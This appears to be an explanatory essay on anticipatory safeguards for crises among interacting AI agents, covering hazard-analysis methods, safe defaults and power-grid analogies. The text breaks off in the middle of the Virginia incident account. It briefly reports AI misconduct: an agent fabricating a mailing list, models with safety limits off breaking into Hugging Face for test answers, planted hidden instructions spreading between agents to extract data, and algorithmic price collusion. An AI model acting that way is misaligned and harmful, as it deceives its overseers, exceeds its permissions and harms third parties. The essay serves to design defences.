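# Designing safeguards in advance for crises between interacting AI agents

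## What an interaction crisis is and which safeguards are meant for it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through the tools its owner has given it and observing the result. Companies use such agents to answer customers, book freight, set prices and negotiate with suppliers. So far these agents have usually dealt with humans, but they are starting to deal with other agents. Someone else probably built the other agent, or partner, with different instructions and to benefit a different owner.

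An interaction crisis is a fast, high-stakes failure that arises from how several agents respond to each other, even if each works as its owner intended. Engineers normally learn how to prevent failures by studying incident data, the records of earlier real failures of the same kind, but hardly any such records exist for crises between AI agents. Until they do, engineers have to base safeguards on analysis and analogy, which is called anticipatory design. The main candidate safeguards are safe default behaviours, fallback protocols, rate limits, circuit breakers and escalation to humans.

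### How it differs from one agent's malfunction

When a single agent malfunctions, say by deleting a database it should have left alone, its owner can look for the faulty step, reproduce it, and repair or withdraw the agent. In an interaction crisis, the owner may find no such step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this diffuse causation: the harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. A rough test is to run each agent alone. If each behaves well alone but the group still fails, the fault lies in how the agents respond to each other, and an owner who examines only its own agent may never find it. Real cases can be mixed, since one agent's error may start a chain of events that the others' reasonable reactions prolong.

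Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort such failures by the agents' goals and by whether the agents are meant to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To demonstrate it, they trained one language model on US driving rules, which have cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull left. On the same simulated road, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment is small and the models are old, but each specialised model was following a good rule, so a more capable model trained the same way could also fail. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating. They make an exception for split-second decisions and for settings where communication takes too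 many resources, and both are likely in a crisis.

Conflict here means any failure to cooperate among agents whose goals overlap only partly. Formally, an outcome counts as conflict if another outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. A mild example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant did this, the nuisance would grow until nobody could book dinner. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Conflict can also arise quickly when many agents read the same signal and each gains by acting before the rest, because they all sell, withdraw or rebook at once.

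Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, according to Hammond and colleagues. Reid and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper on the same market, put the rise at roughly 36% in markets of two or three stations. Gradual price rises do harm but leave regulators time to respond, so most collusion falls outside the definition of a crisis. Collusion comes closer to a crisis when the agents can move a market quickly. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising.

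### Why waiting for incident data fails

Interaction crises are too harmful and too rare for developers to rely on fixing problems after they occur, as much of engineering does. A company can release a mediocre spam filter and correct it from complaints, because each mistake does little harm and there are thousands a day.

If a crisis strikes once in 20 years on average and is equally likely at any time, the chance of five years without one is e^(−5/20), or about 78%. For a crisis that strikes once in a century, the chance is about 95%. Five quiet years therefore do little to distinguish a serious danger from a remote one, and by the time a second or third crisis allowed a comparison, the agents involved in the first would be long obsolete. People also can't rely on improvising a response, because a failure between agents can cascade faster than a human can intervene, as Reid and colleagues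 point out. And the first crisis may do the damage that the safeguard was supposed to prevent. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, describes the task for finance as ensuring that "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability".

A safeguard designed on guesswork can produce a false trip, acting when there is no crisis, and needlessly halting a busy market does harm. This is a reason to wait, but the harm is usually bounded, and designers can reduce it by testing and adjusting the safeguard. They would have no such chance to correct an unbounded first crisis.

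### What the records hold

Real-world data on agent failures remain scarce, as Reid and colleagues found. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database include only failures that have become public, and companies have a reputational reason not to disclose theirs. Most well-known cases involve one agent and one owner, such as an assistant that deleted its user's email or a coding agent that deleted a live database. Failures between agents have also had little opportunity to occur. In mid-2026, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely had agents coordinate with each other.

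The best-documented failure of interaction comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest. Models from several companies each have a computer, an email account and a lasting memory, and they share a group chat. In the spring of 2025 their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. The other agents saw the file as evidence that the list had existed. Four agents searched for it for about two hours a day over four days, while humans repeatedly told them that there was no list. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the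 addresses of the agents and the help desk.

This is a mixed case, because one agent made the false remark but the way the other agents treated it turned it into four days' work. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains the mechanism: agents compress their memories into summaries, after enough rounds only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as given. Using models from different companies did not prevent this. AI Village reports that the agents finally recognised that the list had never existed, whereas Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in. Either way, the case falls well short of an interaction crisis, because it was slow, it used up little more than computing time, and a single operator ran every agent and could have stopped them all.

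There are even fewer records of contact between agents with different owners. In a later season, the Village's agents held live conversations with more than 15 outside agents, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!*. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a risk assessment that Reid and colleagues cite counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden instructions for other agents to follow. The count does not measure how much damage those attempts did. In tests at Microsoft, a single malicious message travelled from agent to agent and extracted private data at each step. This is good evidence that such chains are possible, but the tests do not measure how often they occur outside a laboratory.

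No larger failure between agents of different owners seems to have made the news between June and early December 2026, though a small or hushed-up one could easily have escaped notice. The largest agent incident of those months was of a different kind. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models, with their safety limits switched off for a hacking test, broke into the company Hugging Face because it held the test's answers. The press did carry warnings about crises between agents. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reported Breeden's concern that trading agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility. In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a similar concern from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee.

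### An invented example: the freight exchange

The following example is invented because no real case is suitable. Ten companies run a total of 200 purchasing agents that book freight on a shared exchange. Each agent holds five reservations, for a total of 1,000, and normally sends four requests a minute. Together the agents send 800 requests a minute, and the exchange can process 2,000. A help desk of 30 people handles whatever the software cannot. The figures are made up, but the setting is close to practice. Reid and colleagues describe agents that already negotiate freight rates for operators such as DHL and Ryder, mostly with humans on the carriers' side.

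Suppose a storm closes a port. Every agent tries to replace its five reservations and asks two carriers about each, which adds 2,000 requests to the usual 800. The exchange processes 2,000 and drops 800. Agents whose requests go unanswered then try several other carriers in the next minute, as a keen human buyer might. The number of carriers they try determines whether the overload clears or grows.

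| Minute | Requests, if each failure leads to three new tries | Unanswered | Requests, if each failure leads to two new tries | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 800 | 2,800 | 800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 400 |
| 3 | 4,400 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 800 | 0 |

Normal traffic leaves room for 1,200 extra requests a minute. If each failure leads to k new tries, u unanswered requests in one minute become ku − 1,200 in the next, so the overload grows whenever u exceeds 1,200/(k − 1). That threshold is 600 for three tries and 1,200 for two. The storm left 800 requests unanswered, so the overload grows with three tries and shrinks with two. No agent has malfunctioned in either column. A company would not have found the problem by testing its own fleet of 20 agents, because in the same storm they would send 280 requests in the first minute, a seventh of what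 the exchange can handle.

### The five safeguards

A safe default is what an agent does by itself when it no longer knows what is going on. It takes effect early and locally, and it works even when every channel is down because it doesn't depend on messages from anyone. For example, a freight agent that gets no answers might keep its five reservations and send nothing new. Designers need to choose the default carefully, because 200 agents may all switch to it in the same minute. If the default were to cancel and each agent had five reservations, they would cancel 1,000 at about the same time.

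A fallback protocol is a rule, agreed beforehand and known to all parties, for how to proceed when a partner or a channel fails. It takes effect once one side notices the failure. For example, the exchange and the ten companies might agree that an unanswered request counts as refused, and that each agent then waits for an assigned slot before it tries again. A sensible rule is not enough if each party keeps its own. In the experiment by Hammond and colleagues, both driving models had a sound rule for ambulances, but not a shared one.

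A rate limit caps how many actions an agent or a group of agents may take in a given time. It is always on, so it works without anyone having to recognise a crisis first. A limit of ten requests per agent per minute would hold the exchange's traffic to 2,000 requests per minute even in the storm, but agents with urgent bookings would have to wait.

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It acts later than a rate limit, once trouble is visible, and it can stop every agent at once. On the freight exchange, the quantity might be the number of unanswered requests, which the exchange can count but no single company can see. The halt gives queues time to clear and people time to look. Because the agents it stops belong to others, the authority to halt them depends on how much governance their owners share (Reid and colleagues distinguish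 three tiers).

Escalation hands a decision from an agent to a human. It is the slowest of the five safeguards and suits decisions that no rule settles in advance, such as which of two hospitals' shipments gets the last truck. Breeden, quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, thinks that relying on a human in the loop for every action "is unlikely to be realistic". If each of the 200 freight agents escalated one case in the same minute, every person on the help desk would have six or seven waiting. A similar queue formed for Waymo's driverless cars in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The humans also need power over the agents. In the AI Village, people repeatedly gave the right answer, but the search continued. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause a workflow or revoke an agent's access to its tools.

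## Finding what could go wrong when there are no incident records

Engineers designing safeguards have to decide which quantity trips a circuit breaker, when an agent switches to its safe default, and which decisions go to a human. Without incident data, they have to base these choices on hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before it has caused any.

Most of the older methods look for parts that might break, but an interaction crisis may happen without any part breaking. A better starting point is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004. It treats accidents as failures of control, and it allows for parts that all work as specified but cause harm together. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from a car ferry service in Washington state, in which the ferries,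 the cars and an anti-theft device all worked. A local rental company had fitted its cars with the device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferry's movement therefore disabled all the company's cars on board. They could not drive off at the port, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

### The four steps of STPA

Analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. For the freight exchange, these might be a delivery that never arrives, money spent on trucks that nobody needs, and an outage that stops all ten companies from booking. The analysts then derive hazards from the losses. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Two companies holding a booking for the same truck is therefore a hazard even when a spare truck is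 nearby. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out component names. An entry such as "the booking agent crashes" would tie the analysts to one cause before they had looked for others.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls whom. Each controller sends control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback from it. Control here means making decisions towards a goal with some authority, and it doesn't imply obedience. For example, air traffic control has authority over pilots, but a pilot may refuse an instruction to keep the flight safe. Agents from different companies have no authority over each other, so the diagram places them side by side, with horizontal arrows for the messages between them. If two such controllers act on the same thing without communicating, each may assume that the other is dealing with a problem.

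Next, for each control action, the analysts ask whether harm could follow in four cases: the action is missing; a controller takes it when it shouldn't, or in the wrong form; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The last case applies only to actions that continue over time, such as braking. Every answer has to include the circumstances in which harm could follow, because engineers would never have built in an action that was always dangerous. An aircraft's automatic brakes, for example, are useful on landing but dangerous during take-off.

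In the fourth step, the analysts work out how each dangerous case could come about. The controller may have had late or false feedback, its rules may be wrong, a part may have broken, or the controller may have given the right command and nobody carried it out. The analysts then turn their findings into requirements. Many of these forbid a hazard, such as "no truck may have two bookings". Others begin with "if the hazard occurs" and specify how to limit the damage.

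### One message: the booking confirmation

In the freight example, suppose a purchasing agent asks a carrier for a truck, the carrier accepts, and the exchange sends both a confirmation. The confirmation reserves the truck, so it counts as a control action, but for the purchasing agent it is also feedback on its request. Analysts don't need to spend long choosing a label, because a message they wrongly file as feedback will come up again in the fourth step. Although the message has no duration, the reservation it creates does, and the last two rows of the table deal with that.

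| Question | Hazardous case | What follows | First symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The carrier has accepted, but no confirmation reaches the agent | The agent books a second truck for the same load | A request without a reply |
| Wrong | The exchange confirms one truck to two companies | Both stop looking, and one load stays behind | None until the truck fails to arrive |
| Too late | The confirmation comes after the agent has booked elsewhere | Two trucks for one load, then a cancellation | A quick reversal |
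| Out of order | A cancellation arrives before the confirmation it refers to | The exchange reserves a truck that nobody wants | A cancellation that matches no booking |
| Reservation ends too soon | The exchange releases the truck while the load is on its way | The load has no truck | None until loading |
| Reservation lasts too long | An agent keeps a truck after its load has gone another way | Trucks stand empty while other agents search | Many bookings, few departures |

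The third case can arise in the storm without any malfunction, because every agent asks two carriers about each load. An agent can withdraw the second request if the first carrier confirms promptly, but when confirmations are late, both carriers may accept. At worst, the agents hold 2,000 trucks for 1,000 loads and must send 1,000 cancellations to an exchange that is already overloaded.

A simple cause would be two incompatible waiting times. Suppose agents give up on a carrier after 30 seconds, but the exchange can take up to 60 seconds to reply when busy. The companies may have had good reasons for choosing 30 seconds, and the exchange never promised a reply in less than 60. A company that tested its agents on a quiet day, when replies took two seconds, would not notice the problem. The resulting requirement concerns both sides, because an agent's waiting time must be longer than the longest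 time the exchange may take to reply.

STPA can find such a mismatch only if the diagram includes both waiting times. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over. Under that rule, the rental company would have analysed only its cars and the ferry operator only its ships, and both might have missed the problem with the anti-theft device. A freight company that analysed only its own agents would leave out the exchange's reply time. The exchange, or the ten companies together, would therefore be better placed to do the analysis than any one company.

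### Failure mode analysis and guide words

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Engineers divide the system into parts, list the ways each part could fail, and trace each failure's effect on the whole. For the freight exchange, the list would include a crashed server or a corrupted message, and so probably the missing confirmation. It is much less likely to include the two waiting times, because neither is a failure of the part it belongs to.

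In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team, usually of five or six people and a leader, goes through the design and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" or "reverse" to each intended flow or message. The team would quickly come to "no confirmation" and "late confirmation", so it could fill in much of the table above. But the team looks for departures from the design, and in the ferry case the anti-theft device worked as designed. STPA is the only one of the three methods designed to look for faults between components. Teikari, who compared the methods for use in nuclear plants, reports that in some systems STPA has revealed faults that the older methods had missed.

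STPA's advantage over FMEA is a matter of degree, though. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. It counted 13 hazards found by both analyses, nine found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA. None of those eight concerned the interaction of components, which fits the theory. But about a quarter of the shared hazards did, so FMEA can find interaction hazards too. The eight hazards that STPA missed also contradict Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA has found everything the older methods found in every comparison so far. The study covered only one system and analysed it once with each method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people who used it.

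Another drawback of FMEA is its scoring system. Users score each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores into a risk priority number. Without incident records, the probability score is a guess. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that the multiplication is also unsound, because the scores give only an order, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give the same product as 8, 3 and 8, which is 192, but raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second. STPA doesn't require these scores, but its users have to set priorities in another way, for instance by ranking the losses and giving each hazard the rank of the loss it leads to.

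### Applying the methods to AI

Safety researchers have recently begun using STPA on AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a published safety argument for an AI model and concluded that it can reveal causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to derive requirements, including that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's real capabilities. This would be hard to guarantee when agents from different companies interact, because one company can switch its agent to a stronger model without telling anyone.

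*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that carries out hazard analyses. Its diagram contains the model, the software that checks the model's output, a gate that releases finished reports and an engineer on call. Asking the four questions revealed a call to the model that nobody logs and a report that is emailed with unresolved errors. Missing records and premature messages are also plausible hazards on the freight exchange. But all three works focus on a model or tool and its supervision, and dealings between rival firms' agents raise other problems.

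In the fourth step, analysts ask why an agent might act wrongly. They can draw on a list from the Gradient Institute, the Australian organisation behind the 2026 study by Reid and colleagues. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways in which groups of language-model agents fail. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent misreads the date on a confirmation and others plan warehouse slots around the error. Communication failures include lost information and conversations that repeat without making progress. Monoculture collapse can follow when many agents run on similar models, since an oddly worded confirmation that misleads one of them may mislead them all. In conformity bias, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them, as the AI Village's agents did with the imaginary mailing list.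 Agents with a deficient theory of mind make false assumptions about what other agents know or want, for example that a carrier has heard about the closed port. In a mixed-motive failure, each agent makes a second booking for good reasons, and together they leave too few trucks.

The list covers agents that a single organisation configures and deploys, so it leaves out deliberate attacks and most conflicts of interest between owners. Reid and colleagues want evidence from simulations, observation and deliberate attempts to break the system to agree before an organisation relies on it.

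### How many hazards an analysis catches

Nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards, so researchers test methods of hazard analysis by comparing their results with each other or with incidents that staff have reported. Both comparisons suggest that even a careful analysis misses many hazards.

In the best-controlled comparison, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each. The methods were STPA, FMEA and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Of all the safety requirements that the students found for a system, groups using STPA found 44% on average, compared with 33% for FMEA and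 23% for fault trees, so even the STPA groups missed more than half. Students using STPA found 36% more requirements than those using FMEA but took 23% longer (116 minutes compared with 94). The students were beginners, and each average is based on only three group sessions.

Later tests also favour STPA, but not by a wide margin. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared four methods with a benchmark analysis and found that STPA had the highest hit rate. However, a different analyst used each method, so the result may reflect differences in the analysts' skill. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) also found that STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and accuracy were only weak to moderate, and not significantly different from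 those of two other methods that examine whole systems.

Different methods also find different dangers. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops about a London service for patients on blood thinners, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group used a guide-word method similar to HAZOP and found 61 risks in two hours. The other used a hospital version of FMEA and found 72 in six hours. Each group found fewer than half of the risks on the other's list. Neither list overlapped much with the risks the service already knew about from investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

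Comparing an analysis with real incidents tests it more directly. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then looked up 22 incidents with these drugs. The teams had listed the type of 13 of them, or 59%. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the records. STPA's first question, about what happens if an action is missing, directly covers omitted doses, though that is easy to see in hindsight. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that analysts of lung radiotherapy in Britain had anticipated 25 of 38 incidents, or 66%. When chemical engineers review an earlier analysis after an accident, they commonly find that it had identified only about half of the important scenarios.

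Analysts would probably do worse with agents than these figures suggest. The hospital teams knew their work from long experience, and the antibiotic incidents had happened before the analysis began. Nobody has comparable experience with a new exchange between agents.

Using several analysts helps. Dallat, Salmon and Goode found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that another method that examines whole systems was highly valid once they pooled the participants' results. If each analyst independently caught 60% of hazards, two would catch 84% between them and three would catch 94%. But colleagues tend to overlook the same things, as the two hospital teams did with omitted doses. If nobody in the profession would think of a fifth of the hazards, an analyst who catches 60% overall must be catching 75% of the rest. Three such analysts would together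 catch 79% of all hazards, and adding more colleagues could not raise that above 80%.

AI models can do much of the work. Even 25 control actions produce 100 questions before the fourth step begins. But ten copies of one model may have the same blind spots, so they are not equivalent to ten independent analysts. They may also share those blind spots with the agents under analysis if those agents run on the same model.

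### Designing for symptoms

Suppose the freight exchange has ten serious ways to fail and an analysis has a 60% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Even three fully independent analyses, which together have a 94% chance of finding each failure, would find all ten only about half the time. Designers who build one safeguard for each cause on their list should therefore expect a cause that isn't on it. They can prepare for it by making safeguards respond to symptoms that many causes share.

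STPA already encourages safeguards that don't depend on the cause of a problem, because Leveson and Thomas define hazards regardless of cause. One of their requirements is that if two aircraft come too close, something must detect this and prevent a collision. This applies equally to a pilot's mistake, a faulty instrument and a wrong instruction from the ground. Similarly, price movements triggered the five-second pause on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) during the flash crash of 2010, without any diagnosis of who was selling or why.

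On the freight exchange, monitoring three symptoms would catch problems with many different causes. Message volume rises during a storm, after a faulty update that makes agents retry too often, or when agents pass on a hidden instruction. Repeated reversals are bookings that agents cancel soon after making them. If agents cancel 1,000 of 2,000 new bookings within minutes, something is wrong, whether the cause is late confirmations or two agents working on the same load. Missing replies can come from an overloaded exchange, a carrier's crashed computer or a broken network.

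An agent's response to a symptom has to be tolerable whichever cause produced it. If replies are missing because the exchange is overloaded, the agent should send fewer messages. If they are missing because one carrier's computer has crashed, it should try another carrier. An agent that can't tell which has happened could wait a minute before trying elsewhere. This relieves the exchange if it is overloaded, and delays the agent by a minute if a carrier has crashed. Trying three more carriers at once would be fine after a crash but disastrous if the exchange were overloaded.

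Symptoms can also appear when nothing is wrong. Before a holiday, the exchange might receive 1,800 requests a minute and answer them all. A safeguard triggered by volume alone might halt it unnecessarily. In the storm, the exchange receives 2,800 requests a minute and leaves 800 unanswered. A safeguard that required both high volume and missing replies would trigger only in the storm, but it would miss a slow failure in which volume stayed normal. Designers can also pick the wrong symptom. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, automatic load shedding, which cuts off some users to save the rest of the grid, responded to falling frequency, but the collapse had begun with rising voltage.

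Some hazards have no early symptom. When the exchange confirms one truck to two companies, traffic looks normal until a load isn't picked up. This hazard needs its own safeguard, such as a rule that the exchange refuses to confirm a truck that already has a booking. The last column of the table is worth filling in because designers have to prevent the cause of any hazard marked "none" there.

The three symptoms also differ in who can detect them. Only the exchange can measure total volume or count reversals across all ten companies, but each agent can count its own missing replies, even when it can no longer reach anyone else.

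## Choosing what an agent does by default when it is unsure

An agent that no longer receives replies needs a default action. Stopping suits few systems that others depend on, though it works for a table saw, which is harmless when still. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and Waymo's driverless cars blocked streets when they stalled during the San Francisco blackout.

For a software agent, "stop" is also ambiguous. A freight agent that gets no confirmations could stop sending requests and keep its five reservations, or it could withdraw completely and release them. Withdrawing often protects the party that withdraws but passes the problem to the others. Releasing the reservations would leave five loads without a truck and the carriers with five trucks to fill, even though it looks more cautious because the agent no longer commits its owner to bookings it can't check.

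### Three tests for a default

Designers can check whether any proposed default is safe when only one agent follows it, when all agents follow it at once, and when it lasts for hours.

The first question is the one companies usually ask, because they can answer it in their own laboratories. The second matters because agents on the same exchange lose their confirmations simultaneously and, if they follow the same rule, also act simultaneously. Agents built on the same model may even share a threshold that nobody wrote down. The third matters because designers tend to imagine a short interruption, but a default that is harmless for five minutes may have to last a weekend.

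Designers can calculate an answer to the second question if they know how many extra requests the shared system can handle. The freight exchange can normally handle 1,200 extra requests a minute, or six per agent. A default that made each agent send ten extra messages in a minute would therefore fail the test even on a quiet day. During the storm the exchange has no spare capacity, so only a default that adds no messages would pass.

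### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Electric current in the continental European grid alternates at 50 hertz (Hz), and the frequency is practically the same from Portugal to Poland. It rises when generators produce more power than customers use and falls when they produce less. In 2005 and 2006, Germany began requiring all generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Solar power was then a negligible part of German supply, according to Döring of the consultancy Ecofys.

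This was a sensible default for a single solar installation. A high frequency means the grid has too much power, and switching off reduces the surplus. An unusual frequency can also mean a neighbourhood has lost its connection to the main grid. Panels that kept feeding the isolated wires could endanger people who thought the wires were dead.

But by mid-2012, Germany had about 31 GW of solar panels, some 70% of them on the low-voltage network. Suppose 9 GW of solar power is running under the old rule when a fault leaves the grid with a surplus of 2 GW and the frequency reaches 50.2 Hz. All 9 GW switches off, turning the surplus into a shortage of 7 GW, while the European grid keeps enough reserve for a sudden loss of about 3 GW. The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* also gives 9 GW as the amount that could be lost, while Döring puts the worst case at about 14 GW.

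If the frequency then recovered and all the panels switched on again together, they could push it back above 50.2 Hz and have to switch off again. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the engineering and certification company DNV, calls this the yo-yo effect. It also points out that nobody could have found the fault by testing one inverter, the device that connects a solar panel to the grid, because each inverter did what the rule required.

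The rule stayed the same as Germany's solar capacity grew. At 300 MW, it could disconnect solar power equal to at most a tenth of the grid's reserve, and at 9 GW it could disconnect three times the reserve. A default can therefore become dangerous simply because more people adopt it, so designers need to repeat the calculation as use grows. For example, if each freight agent releases five reservations, the exchange receives 100 messages from 20 agents and 10,000 from 2,000 agents.

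*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), commissioned by grid operators and the solar industry, recommended changing the settings of all installations above 10 kW that had started operating since September 2005. There were about 315,000 of these units, with a capacity of some 9 GW, and the estimated cost was €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per unit. Later accounts, including Döring's, put the number of units at about 400,000. Most units needed a visit from an electrician, which limited progress to 8,500 to 11,000 units a month. The government made the retrofit compulsory in July 2012, with a deadline at the end of 2014. In August 2014, pv magazine reported that about half the installations were done.

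Entering a different number at the factory would have cost almost nothing. AI agents should be easier to correct than inverters, since their owners can update them remotely, but someone would still have to notice the shared setting and persuade all the owners to change it.

### What the grid split of 2006 had already revealed

The German retrofit seems to be only partly an example of anticipatory design. Engineers removed the danger before it caused a blackout, but they had seen much of the mechanism at work five years earlier.

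At about 22:10 on 4 November 2006, a series of power lines in northern Germany tripped, and the European grid split into three parts. UCTE, then the association of grid operators, states in its *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* that more than 15 million households lost power. The western part was 8.9 GW short of power, so its frequency fell to 49 Hz. Bialek (2024) reports that this fall caused another 10.7 GW of generation to switch off, more than the original shortage. About 60% of wind plants in the area disconnected, as did 30% of combined heat and power plants. These disconnections protected the plants but made the shortage worse. Automatic load shedding then helped to restore the balance.

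The north-eastern part had the opposite problem, a surplus of about 10 GW and a frequency of up to 51.4 Hz. Disconnected generators there came back online without coordination while the grid still had too much power. UCTE found that this created very severe conditions and delayed the recovery.

The event showed that small generators could disconnect in large numbers at a shared threshold, and that their return could also do harm. Solar panels played no role, since it was night. UCTE recommended that small generators, including existing ones, follow the same rules as large power stations when frequency or voltage varied, but Germany kept connecting solar panels with the 50.2 Hz setting until 2011. Germany took even longer to deal with the opposite problem, plants that switched off when the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. BMWi puts their capacity at 27 GW. The government did not adopt a rule to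 retrofit them until December 2014, eight years after falling frequency had disconnected so many plants in the west.

The engineers of 2011 had some incident data, but it came from other generators and mostly covered falling frequency. They added up how much solar power shared one setting and compared the total with the reserve. Designers of AI agents could make the same comparison before an incident happens, if someone collects the settings.

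*Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), by UCTE's successor ENTSO-E, shows how precise such a comparison can be. ENTSO-E simulated a sudden loss of 2 GW of consumption on a day of very low demand, with the frequency already at 50.1 Hz. Even after the planned German and Italian retrofits, 6,253 MW of generation would switch off at 50.2 Hz. The frequency would then fall within seconds to 49.5 Hz, where several more gigawatts would switch off, and the grid would have to cut off customers. If only 4,500 MW switched off at 50.2 Hz, the fall would stop just above 49.7 Hz and no customer would lose power. ENTSO-E therefore recommended 4,500 MW as the limit for all of continental Europe.

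ENTSO-E did not estimate how likely such a day was. It compared the limit to a building's fire stairs, which architects include however unlikely a fire is. This approach suits crises between agents, because nobody can calculate a meaningful probability for them. Designers choose a disturbance the system must withstand, then check whether the system would survive it if all the agents followed their defaults.

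### Two ways to avoid acting in unison

The German study offered two remedies. The first was to replace the switch-off with a gradual reduction, so that an inverter lowers its output as the frequency rises and raises it again as the frequency falls. Suppose, for simplicity, that output falls in a straight line from 100% at 50.2 Hz to zero at 51.2 Hz. At 50.3 Hz, 9 GW of solar output would fall by 0.9 GW. If the surplus was 2 GW, the reduction would cancel it at about 50.42 Hz, and the frequency would stop rising.

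The second remedy still let each inverter switch off completely, but set different cut-off points for different types of inverter. If ten groups of 0.9 GW switch off at 50.3 Hz, 50.4 Hz and so on up to 51.2 Hz, total output falls in steps that nearly match a gradual reduction. The group as a whole then has a gradual default, even though each unit's default is still abrupt. This was useful for older inverters, because an electrician only had to change a setting. The study's forecast was that about a third of the conversions would use gradual reduction and the rest would use spread cut-off points.

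Both remedies also apply to agents. An agent could reduce its activity gradually, for example by cutting its new requests by a fifth when a fifth of its recent ones have gone unanswered. The exchange could spread the cut-off points by giving each of the 200 agents a different threshold between two and twelve minutes of silence. About 20 agents a minute would then switch to their default. After four minutes of silence, 40 would have switched and 160 would still be working normally.

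But the thresholds have to be spread across the whole population. If designers give each type of agent its own threshold and half the agents are of one type, that half will still switch together. New clusters can also form around another convenient number. According to ENTSO-E's inventory, after the German and Italian programmes almost 9 GW of small generators across Europe would still have switched off at 50.5 Hz, about as much as in the original problem.

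### The data centres that left the grid together

In July 2024, the US grid had a similar problem with customers instead of generators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, reconstructs the event in its *Incident Review*.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a part that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, as designed, because many faults clear on their own. This fault persisted, so each attempt caused another short circuit. Within 82 seconds, the local voltage dipped six times to between 25% and 40% of its normal level, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

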